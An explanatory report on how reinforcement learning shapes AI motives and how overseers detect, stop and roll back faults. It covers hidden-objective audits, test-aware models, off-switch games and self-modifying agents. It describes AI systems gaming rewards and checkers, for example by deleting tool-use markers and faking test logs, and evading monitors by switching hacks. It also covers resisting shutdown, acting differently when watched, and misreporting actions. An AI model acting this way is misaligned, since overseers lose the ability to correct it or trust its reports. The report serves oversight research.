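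expected reward = p × average reward when reward-seeking + (1 − p) × average reward otherwise

Training makes reward-seeking more common as long as it earns more on average than the local skill. Training also improves each approach faster the more often the system uses it. Suppose reward-seeking makes up 1% of attempts and succeeds 70% of the time, while the local skill succeeds 50% of the time. In a single environment, the local skill gets 99% of the practice, so it may well catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. If it does, reward-seeking loses its advantage.

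Suppose there are 100 environments, and each lesson in reward-seeking carries over to every other environment at a tenth of its strength. The reward-seeking habit then gets 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, times the reinforcement that a single environment would give it. If local skills don't carry over, each improves only through practice in its own environment. The ratio is the same if developers spread a fixed amount of training over the 100 environments. Each local skill then gets 1% of the practice it would get in a run devoted to its own environment, while the reward-seeking habit gets 10.9% of the reinforcement it would get in such a run.

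In the post's simulations, reward-seeking came to dominate when there were enough varied environments, and the rarer it was at the start, the more environments this took. This result depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and carrying over between environments at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes that improving at one approach doesn't help with the other, which the post acknowledges is probably unrealistic.

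One reader of the post objected that arithmetic also carries over between environments, and it is not reward-seeking. Varied training should also favour useful general skills, and presumably a general habit of doing what the user asked. When every grader is accurate, that habit can earn as much reward as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage where the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for, so repairing faulty graders may help prevent the motive as well as the hacks. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, argues that training could equally favour motives close to reward-seeking that carry different risks, so a test for one motive would not rule out the others.

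The model's starting point also matters. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect in another simplified model, where the strategies the model happens to try early can determine what it finally learns. Puria (2026) explains in *Puria's Shortform* that rewarding a behavior strengthens both the skill and the motive behind it, at the expense of competing motives. An overseer should therefore measure how often a model reasons about graders before reinforcement learning begins, and again early in the run, while the habit is still rare.

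Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a more general theoretical framework called trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which should help developers find the cause of a harmful trait rather than only suppress its effects. Most arguments about why traits spread have been qualitative, and the researchers offer these measurements as a common basis for testing them.

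Van der Weij and colleagues checked whether their framework describes how traits change across several training methods and models. Those checks do not confirm the toy model's prediction that variety makes reward-seeking more likely. Testing that prediction would require training runs that use the same amount of computing but different numbers of environments, then measuring something such as the grader gap in each. *Physics of RL* proposes similar experiments on small models, in which researchers would set the initial rate of reward-seeking and its advantage themselves. The o3 trend fits the prediction but does not test it, because there was no run with less variety to compare it with.

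In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how goals carry over to new situations in simpler agents. They trained agents in more than 100 ways, on one or more tasks in sequence, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that conspicuous features of the environments drove what the agents went on to pursue. In coding environments, the tests are often among the most conspicuous features, which may be one reason models learn to focus on them.

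### Audits for hidden objectives

The grader gap tests for one motive that the researchers specified in advance. In an audit for hidden objectives, the auditors must work out what a model is pursuing without knowing what to look for. They can question the model, compare its behavior across unusual situations, search its training data, and examine its internal activity.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden aim. They taught a model about a set of supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others that it had only read about, so it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models. Four teams investigated the model without being told this aim. Three found it using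 training data, internal signals and unusual prompts, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

The experiment suggests that auditors need access to a model's weights and training data, although four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributes. The experiment also had a known answer, because the model's objective was planted. Auditors who find nothing in a real model cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or they missed it. A partial remedy is to mix models with planted objectives in with the real ones and record how many the auditors detect, just as an overseer can test a monitor with planted bad episodes.

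Audits also take a lot of skilled work, and researchers hope to automate them. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI system on a large collection of experiments on another model. A person could then ask the system whether the model has an objective it would not disclose, or whether the model's written reasoning determines its answers. The system would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce evidence that people could check. The proposal is a research plan and has no results yet. The evidence would have to be good enough that users need not take the system's answers on trust.

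### Models that recognise tests

Any test of a model's motives is weaker if the model knows it is a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in a prompt, some models treated the statement as a trap. One model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that the real graders would reward that choice, so it behaved like a model that cares about users even though it was explicitly trying to please a grader.

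Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests, but it recognises 60% of the tests and always behaves well in those. All the misbehavior comes from the other 40%, where the rate is 2% / 0.4, or 5%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, 5% is the better estimate of how often it will misbehave there. This correction works only if the overseer can tell which tests the model recognised and if the unrecognised ones resemble real use in other ways. Counting the transcripts in which the model mentions a test gives only a minimum for the number it recognised, because it may recognise others without saying so.

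Researchers can measure how much knowing about a test changes a model's behavior by adding a sentence that says the task is a test, as in the honeypot experiment with Claude Fable 5.2. A small drop in misbehavior is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model may have recognized the test without being told.

Overseers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, with the untidy files and incomplete instructions that real users provide. Another approach is to adjust the model's internal activity. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in a different style during tests, then used this approach to make it write as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a sign of a test. They knew how the model should behave outside tests because they had trained the difference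 into it. An overseer of an ordinary model needs another point of comparison, such as records of its behaviour in real use.

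## Stopping, correcting and rolling back a learning system

When a monitor or a test finds a fault, overseers can do anything from blocking one action to withdrawing a model that people already use. Stronger measures undo more of the damage, but they cause more disruption and need better evidence.

| Intervention | Evidence that justifies it | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
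| Block one action | A reasonable suspicion that the action would do serious harm | Reviewers' time, and some harmless actions blocked by mistake | The model's tendency to try the action |
| Pause the training run | A sudden change that nobody can explain | Idle computers and a later finish | Everything the model has learned |
| Repair the reward and continue | A reproducible fault in the grader that has caused only a minor habit | Work on the grader | The habit, at least for a while |
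| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Signs that the fault has changed the model more widely, and an earlier checkpoint that passes the tests | All the training since that checkpoint | Actions already taken, and any trait the tests missed |
| Withdraw a released model | Harm to users, or credible signs of it | Disruption for users, and lost revenue | Answers already given, and any copies outside the developer's control |

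Suppose a run uses 10,000 processors that cost $2 an hour each. Pausing for a day costs $480,000, or less if the processors can do other work. Rolling back ten days of training costs $4.8 million. Developers can therefore pause on weaker evidence than they would need for a rollback, though a single alert from a monitor with many false alarms is rarely enough. If the fault is real, continuing to train during the investigation saves nothing, because the developers will have to discard that day's work too.

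### Blocking single actions

An ordinary learner has to try a harmful action, or one like it, before it can learn to avoid it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to prevent even the first mistake by having a person watch programs learn three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, the person checked every frame and blocked actions that would have led to outcomes the researchers had declared catastrophic, such as the paddle moving too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. The person substituted a safe action, and the learner received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the next 12 to 24 hours.

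In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocked learners caused no catastrophes and still played well. Learners that received penalties without being blocked never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Even after a learner had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%.

The method was less successful in Road Runner, a chase game in which the researchers counted losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. Learners often discover that dying at the right moment lets them replay this level, where points are easier to earn. An early Blocker stopped the learner from doing this in the usual way, but after 16 million frames it learned to get caught by waiting in the top right-hand corner, a position the Blocker apparently misclassified. The researchers spent 20 minutes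 correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it. Deaths fell to one in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without oversight.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out the labour cost for Pong:

labour = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed = 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = about 4.4 hours

Collecting the 120 examples took little human time because an untrained learner blunders often. A learner that is already careful might attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, so collecting as many examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with dangerous ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimated that it would take at least a year.

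Later work has mostly been in robotics. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) added demonstrations of the task to the interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several methods that followed. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over from the robot. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the supervisor has to recognise trouble but doesn't need to know the best way to fix it. HIL-SERL stores people's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience.

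These methods generally still need someone to watch the robot. *UniIntervene++* gives that work to a second agent, which learns when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control while the robot's policy is also learning. A person can still take over in an emergency. Using a second agent saves labour, but overseers have two learning systems to check.

### What a learner learns from being stopped

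Saunders and colleagues added a penalty so that the learner would avoid the blocked action in future. Stopping a learner can also teach it something nobody intended. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1.0 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing.

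average reward for outdoor work = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Since 0.5 is less than 0.6, the robot learns to stay inside. The designers were right to value outdoor work more, and the operator was right to bring the robot in from the rain, but together these choices taught it to avoid the more important job. If the robot could reach its off switch, it might learn to disable it for the same reason.

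Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, such as making the robot stand still. When someone presses the button:

probability of an action = θ × its probability under the interruption policy + (1 − θ) × its probability under the robot's own policy

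Here θ is the chance that the press takes effect. The definition requires the robot's own policy to approach the best policy for the uninterrupted task while θ rises toward 1.

Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this point. Both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. Suppose that going outside earns nothing in itself, and that the robot can then carry a box for 1.0 or stand still for 0. Interruptions force it to stand still half the time. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the value of going outside is:

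- Q-learning: 0 + the value of the best next action = 1.0
- Sarsa: 0 + the average value of the next actions actually taken = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The Q-learning robot keeps going outside, while the Sarsa robot stays in to earn 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong correct the Sarsa robot's behavior with Safe Sarsa. When an interruption forces an action on the robot, Safe Sarsa updates using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead. Once that policy favors carrying boxes, the value of going outside approaches 1.0.

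Q-learning gives the right answer only if the system treats standing still as a separate action. If the system records only that carrying a box failed half the time, Q-learning will also value outdoor work at 0.5.

The proof requires the button to fail sometimes early in training, because a robot cannot learn what it could have done in a situation where people always stop it. Under one schedule that meets this requirement, a press works 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000. Few people would accept an emergency stop that fails this often, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the button could become reliable sooner.

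They also left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly, as most reinforcement learning for language models does. The warehouse problem is easy to reproduce with group-relative scoring. Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts at a task. Three succeed and receive a reward of 1, and an overseer stops the fourth because the agent has announced that it will delete a database. If the stopped attempt counts as 0, it scores −0.75 relative to the group average, and the update makes everything in it less likely, including the announcement. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted attempts from the data is also likely to introduce a bias. Here, the remaining attempts would be those in which the overseer noticed nothing wrong.

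Safe interruptibility is meant for systems whose reward is already correct. A robot stopped because of rain should go back to work as before when the rain ends. If an overseer stopped it because the work itself was harmful, it should not resume that work, and someone would also have to change the reward.

### The off-switch game

A system that can plan may also consider a possible shutdown before anyone has tried one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a system would have reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure whether a certain action would help or harm. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

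Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

- acting immediately: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a person who never makes mistakes: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Waiting is better than acting by 0.4, because the person prevents the harm in the 40% of cases where the action is bad. Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad:

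value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 0.5. At 40% it is worth 0.2, the same as acting. In general, if the robot assigns probability p to the action being good, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − e. Waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p, so the robot should defer only to a person who is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that assigns a probability of 99% would defer only to someone with an error rate below 1%.

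The fixed error rate simplifies the arithmetic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, a person who errs 40% of the time when the stakes are +1 or −1 errs less than 2% of the time when they are +10 or −10. This gives the robot more reason to defer on the decisions that matter most.

The paper proves that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than it should be does less good, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

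Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their game, in which the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the switch. If the robot has another source of information, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts the argument for deference only where the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated and it regards human decisions as informative. A system that treats its goal as settled would see an intervention only as interference.

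Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI system might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring would reveal what people really want. The robot may also know something that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to such cases, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the finding that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. In the example, the missing information raises the person's error rate.

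Thornley's theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. This helps designers predict when deference will fail but doesn't prevent the failure. *The Oversight Game* describes an alternative by Nayebi that ranks the robot's objectives in strict order, so that no gain on a lower one can outweigh a loss on a higher one. This approach doesn't rely on the robot being uncertain about what people want.

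A more practical reply, which *The Veto Variable* attributes to Christiano, is to train the system by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. Developers of language models can do this now, without building a system that calculates the value of waiting. The weakness, as with other rewards, is that a reward-seeking model might defer only when it believes a grader is watching.

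### Repairing the reward or returning to a checkpoint

Some faults are harmless enough for developers to repair the reward and continue. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI turned the personality off and removed the faulty reward.

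The fondness for goblins had meanwhile spread to other modes, and testers still saw it in early versions of GPT-5.5. This hardly matters with goblins, but if deception spread and persisted in the same way, that would be a reason to roll back to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared.

Waiting for bad behavior to disappear is also risky. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that reward hacking can subside and then return when models get too little reward from honest solutions. In its experiments, lowering the limit on how many correct attempts could contribute to each update made hacking return sooner in both models tested. Easier problems prevented its return in one model but not in the other.

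*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides good evidence for returning to a checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on examples of insecure code, which can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Only two of the open models consistently developed this wider problem. In the seven open-model runs where it appeared, the last checkpoint with no statistically significant sign of it had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and 75% in the lowest case.

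In these runs, developers could have avoided the measured misbehavior with only a small loss of coding skill, although on average they would have had to discard almost half of the training steps. However, these models learned by imitating fixed examples, and with reinforcement learning the misbehavior may not appear so long after the skill. In Anthropic's study of reward hacking, wider misbehavior appeared at about the time the model learned to hack. An early checkpoint may also misbehave more than it appears to. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early checkpoint of one large model, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained version.

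### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison (2025) quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

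An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 1.0. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.68. If each has half the weight, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.80. Training now favors flattery, even though the main reward still scores the honest answer 0.4 higher.

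Before the release, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to release the update rather than hold it back because of the testers' impressions alone, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was weak evidence against the testers' concerns, because people who enjoy flattery tend to rate a flattering model highly.

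By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the behavior quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The rollback could not undo advice that people had already received. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

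OpenAI then said that problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and unsuitable personality could now block a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and user trials looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

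In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) reports that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead without asking for permission. The 2025 rules were supposed to catch this kind of behavior, though the reports don't establish that those rules led to the decision. Cancelling a release is easier than withdrawing a released model, because nobody outside the company depends on the model yet.

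### Whether retraining removes a behavior

Developers often try to correct a model by training it further, either with penalties for bad behavior or with examples of good behavior. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that penalties reduced reward hacking in one model without preventing it from improving at the real task, and the benefit carried over to coding problems outside the training. The hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

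The result depends on how much of the hacking developers can detect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of environment, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7, for example, it can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. The model also returns the test that checks its answer, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by removing the rule that each number may appear only once.

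Ward and colleagues' monitor could detect only the replaced tests. Penalising the model for replacing tests stopped it from doing so, but it then removed the rule about repeated numbers in about 26% of its attempts, and a developer relying on this monitor would have seen no hacking. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

Retraining a misbehaving model on good examples can leave a similar problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it misbehaved widely, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The misbehavior almost disappeared on standard questions. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the original coding tasks, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, ten times the rate without that cue. At that rate, even a tester who knew which cue to use would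 need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the figure was 25% with the coding cue. The later training on good examples had therefore removed much of the problem rather than just hiding it, but the standard questions could not show how much remained. As after inoculation prompting, overseers should also test the corrected model with prompts close to the training data.

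Ward and colleagues propose a way to remove a behavior by deleting the part of the model that learned it. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of parameters before reinforcement learning begins. When a monitor flags an attempt, training updates only one set, which the developers later delete. Other attempts update both. The model also practises a separate task that offers no opportunity to cheat, using only the set the developers will keep. In the main experiment, the monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it.

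Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly hacked at all, even in ways that the monitor could not detect, and it solved problems without hacking about 16 percentage points more often than the starting model. When the researchers deleted the same parameters without first sorting the updates, the model still hacked in roughly 22% of attempts. GRAFT has to be in place before the model learns the behavior, so it cannot repair a finished model. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

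## Agents that rewrite their own code, instructions and memory

Reloading an earlier checkpoint of a model does not undo changes that an agent has made to the program, instructions or notes around it. These changes can build up over many rounds, since each round starts from the result of the previous one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are out of reach for practical AI systems, because the effect of a change depends on how the model happens to respond to it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system is a coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and a Python program that supplies its tools and directs its work. The first version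 had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Pick a parent from the archive, which holds earlier versions of the agent and begins with just one.
2. Show a reasoning model the record of a task that the parent failed, and ask it to propose a general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change in its own code, which produces a new version, the child.
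4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on about 50 more if it does well enough.
5. Store the child in the archive with its score, provided that it runs and can still edit code.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule for picking a parent. Each version's chance is proportional to a weight:

weight = [1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (s − 0.5)))] / (1 + c)

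Here, s is the share of tasks the version solved and c is the number of children it already has. A version that solved 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 / 5, or 0.10. A version that solved 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker one. Building on a weaker version can lead to better ones later. The best agent's line of descent on one benchmark included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

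The system's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agent gave itself a tool for replacing an exact piece of text instead of a whole file, and started making several attempts at a task and asking a model to pick the best. The best SWE-bench score was only 39% when the first version made all the edits, and 23% when the system kept no archive and always built on its latest version.

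Some of the improvements carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the first version. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent was only about one point ahead of the first version with either of two Claude models, so some of the improvements found there were probably specific to one model.

The agent could not change the model's weights, the tests, the archive, the rule for picking parents, or the mechanism that turned a failed task into an instruction. Other designs restrict the agent less. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools while working on a task. Its overseer has no pause between versions in which to review the changes.

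### Hyperagents and the editable editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because its tests measure programming skill, and editing its own code is a programming task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which proposes and makes changes. The meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

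The researchers ran the system five times in each experiment and reported the median result. On Polyglot, its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, and it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, reaching 71% on unseen papers, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. Finally, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Its score on this task rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 achieved by using the evaluation measure itself as the reward.

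The paper-review agent started from 0% only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of its progress came from learning the right format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress outside programming. After people rewrote its instructions by hand for the new tasks, it reached 59% and 0.348. The hyperagents roughly matched this version without human customisation, and their lead over it was not statistically significant.

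The researchers then tested whether anything the meta agents had learned would help on a new kind of task. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, prevented them from changing further, and had them improve a new task agent that graded solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the task agent's score had risen from 0 to 0.62. With the original meta agent, the median stayed at 0. The starting score again reflected a formatting failure, which the evolved meta agents overcame but the original usually did not. In longer runs of 200 rounds, in which the meta agents could keep changing, runs that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.64, compared with 0.61 for runs that started from scratch. This difference was not significant, so the clearest benefit of starting from evolved hyperagents was faster early improvement.

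The evolved meta agents had built a tool for tracking scores and a memory for plans. In one note, an agent wrote that an earlier change had gone too far, making the reviewer accept 94% of papers, and described a correction. Such notes help an overseer follow what the system is trying to do, but they contain only the agent's own account. The tests and the model's weights stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

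### Agents that use memory and models that train themselves

Some systems change both their weights and the components around them. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) treats these as a separate, mixed type. Self-improving designs also differ in how much of the system an overseer can treat as constant.

| Design | What changes from round to round | What stays fixed |
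|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its tools and working methods | Weights, tests, choice of parents, and the way failures become instructions |
| Hyperagents | The same code, plus the procedure that proposes changes | Weights, tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| Memory-based agents | Stored strategies, or records of earlier attempts | Weights and code |
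| Self-training models | Weights, and often the practice problems | The update rule and the program that checks answers |

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful side effects in several of these designs. They call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution". To study self-training, they tested models before and after training with Absolute Zero, in which a model invents its own practice problems. Every model became less safe, even though the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

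They found a similar loss in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by setting itself tasks of increasing difficulty. After this training, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided clicking on phishing sites.

Memory also had a large effect. SE-Agent, a separate system despite its similar name, writes down strategies from its past programming work and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds, then gave it 160 malicious code requests. Without its notes, it had refused 159 and fully complied with one; with them, it refused 87 and fully complied with 33. The model's weights were the same in both tests. Repeating the test with notes of the same length on an unrelated subject would help show how much of the change came from the strategies and how much from a longer prompt.

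Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 107 and cut full compliance to 21. This is a worthwhile gain for one added instruction, but the agent was still much less safe than it had been without a memory.

### How behaviour can shift with no update to weights or code

An agent with a memory acts, receives feedback, stores both, and reads them before it acts again. Its own past behaviour therefore becomes part of its instructions, which can quickly change what it does. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up the five best-rated similar cases before each reply and copies the action from one of them at random. At first, all five are polite explanations that customers rated 4 out of 5. Then the agent gives a customer an undeserved refund and the customer rates it 5, so the refund becomes one of the cases the agent may copy.

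That case joins the top five, so the chance of a refund on the next request is one in five. A second refund takes five more requests on average. The chance is then two in five, so a third takes 2.5 more, and so on. If every refund earns a 5, the expected number of requests before all five cases are refunds is:

5 + 2.5 + 1.67 + 1.25 = about 10.4

The model and the program have not changed since the first day. Restarting the agent has no effect because the cases are still in the store. Deleting the first refund from the store leaves the later ones that followed from it.

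Shao and colleagues saw something similar when they simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it came to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers tested the agent on only ten questions at a time, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the logs support their explanation of the cause.

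They also wrote 40 cases by hand in which a misleading pattern of past success in an agent's memories pointed to a bad action. In one, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the bad action in more than 60% of the cases. Without the memories, none of the models took it in any case. The researchers chose the memories to mislead, so the figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how often real memories would mislead them.

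The same kind of loop can form within a single task. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of a system it developed with a University of British Columbia laboratory, describes an agent that wrote a fake record of running and passing its tests. The record stayed in the text the agent was working from, and the agent later treated it as evidence that its code worked.

### A score that the agent gamed

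Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine from pretending to use its tools. They scored it out of 2 for actually using them. The agent's program added markers to its log whenever a tool ran, and a checker used the markers to detect fakes. Over 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing invented tool results from its output. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes because it had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This stopped the checker from detecting the problem without fixing it.

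The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agent, and they report that gaming was more common when the code was visible. The agent could still game the checker because it relied on signals from a program the agent could edit. Keeping the record of tool use where the agent could not change it would have prevented this. The researchers found the deletion by reading the archive's record of changes, where it was easy to see. It might be harder to find among thousands of changes, or if an agent had spread it over several.

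Even occasional gaming matters when a system selects the versions that score highest. Suppose a model games its score in one edit out of 100. Over 150 edits, the chance that at least one version has a gamed score is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. If that version scores highest, the system will tend to choose it as the parent of later versions.

### Whether agents learn from their failures

Most self-improving agents look at a failure before they change anything, on the assumption that it shows what to fix. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks the failed task at random, so Rong He could use its public logs to test this assumption. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves four of them. If seeing the failed task made no difference to the edit, that task would have a 10% chance of being among the four. Adding up these chances over 145 edits gives an expected 16.4 cases in which the child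 solves the task that prompted the edit, compared with 12 in the logs.

The failures shown were no more likely to be repaired than the others, and the test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points or more. Early in the run, three different failures had led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines. The feedback may still have been useful. The system asks for general improvements, and this test would not detect a change that helped with every failure equally.

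Selection alone could have raised the scores. A typical edit on SWE-bench repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. Rong He simulated the search with edits that sometimes helped and sometimes did harm, but had no effect on average. The best simulated agent reached a median score of 51%, close to the real system's 50%. This match shows that the rising score is poor evidence that the agent understood its mistakes, though it doesn't prove that selection caused the entire rise.

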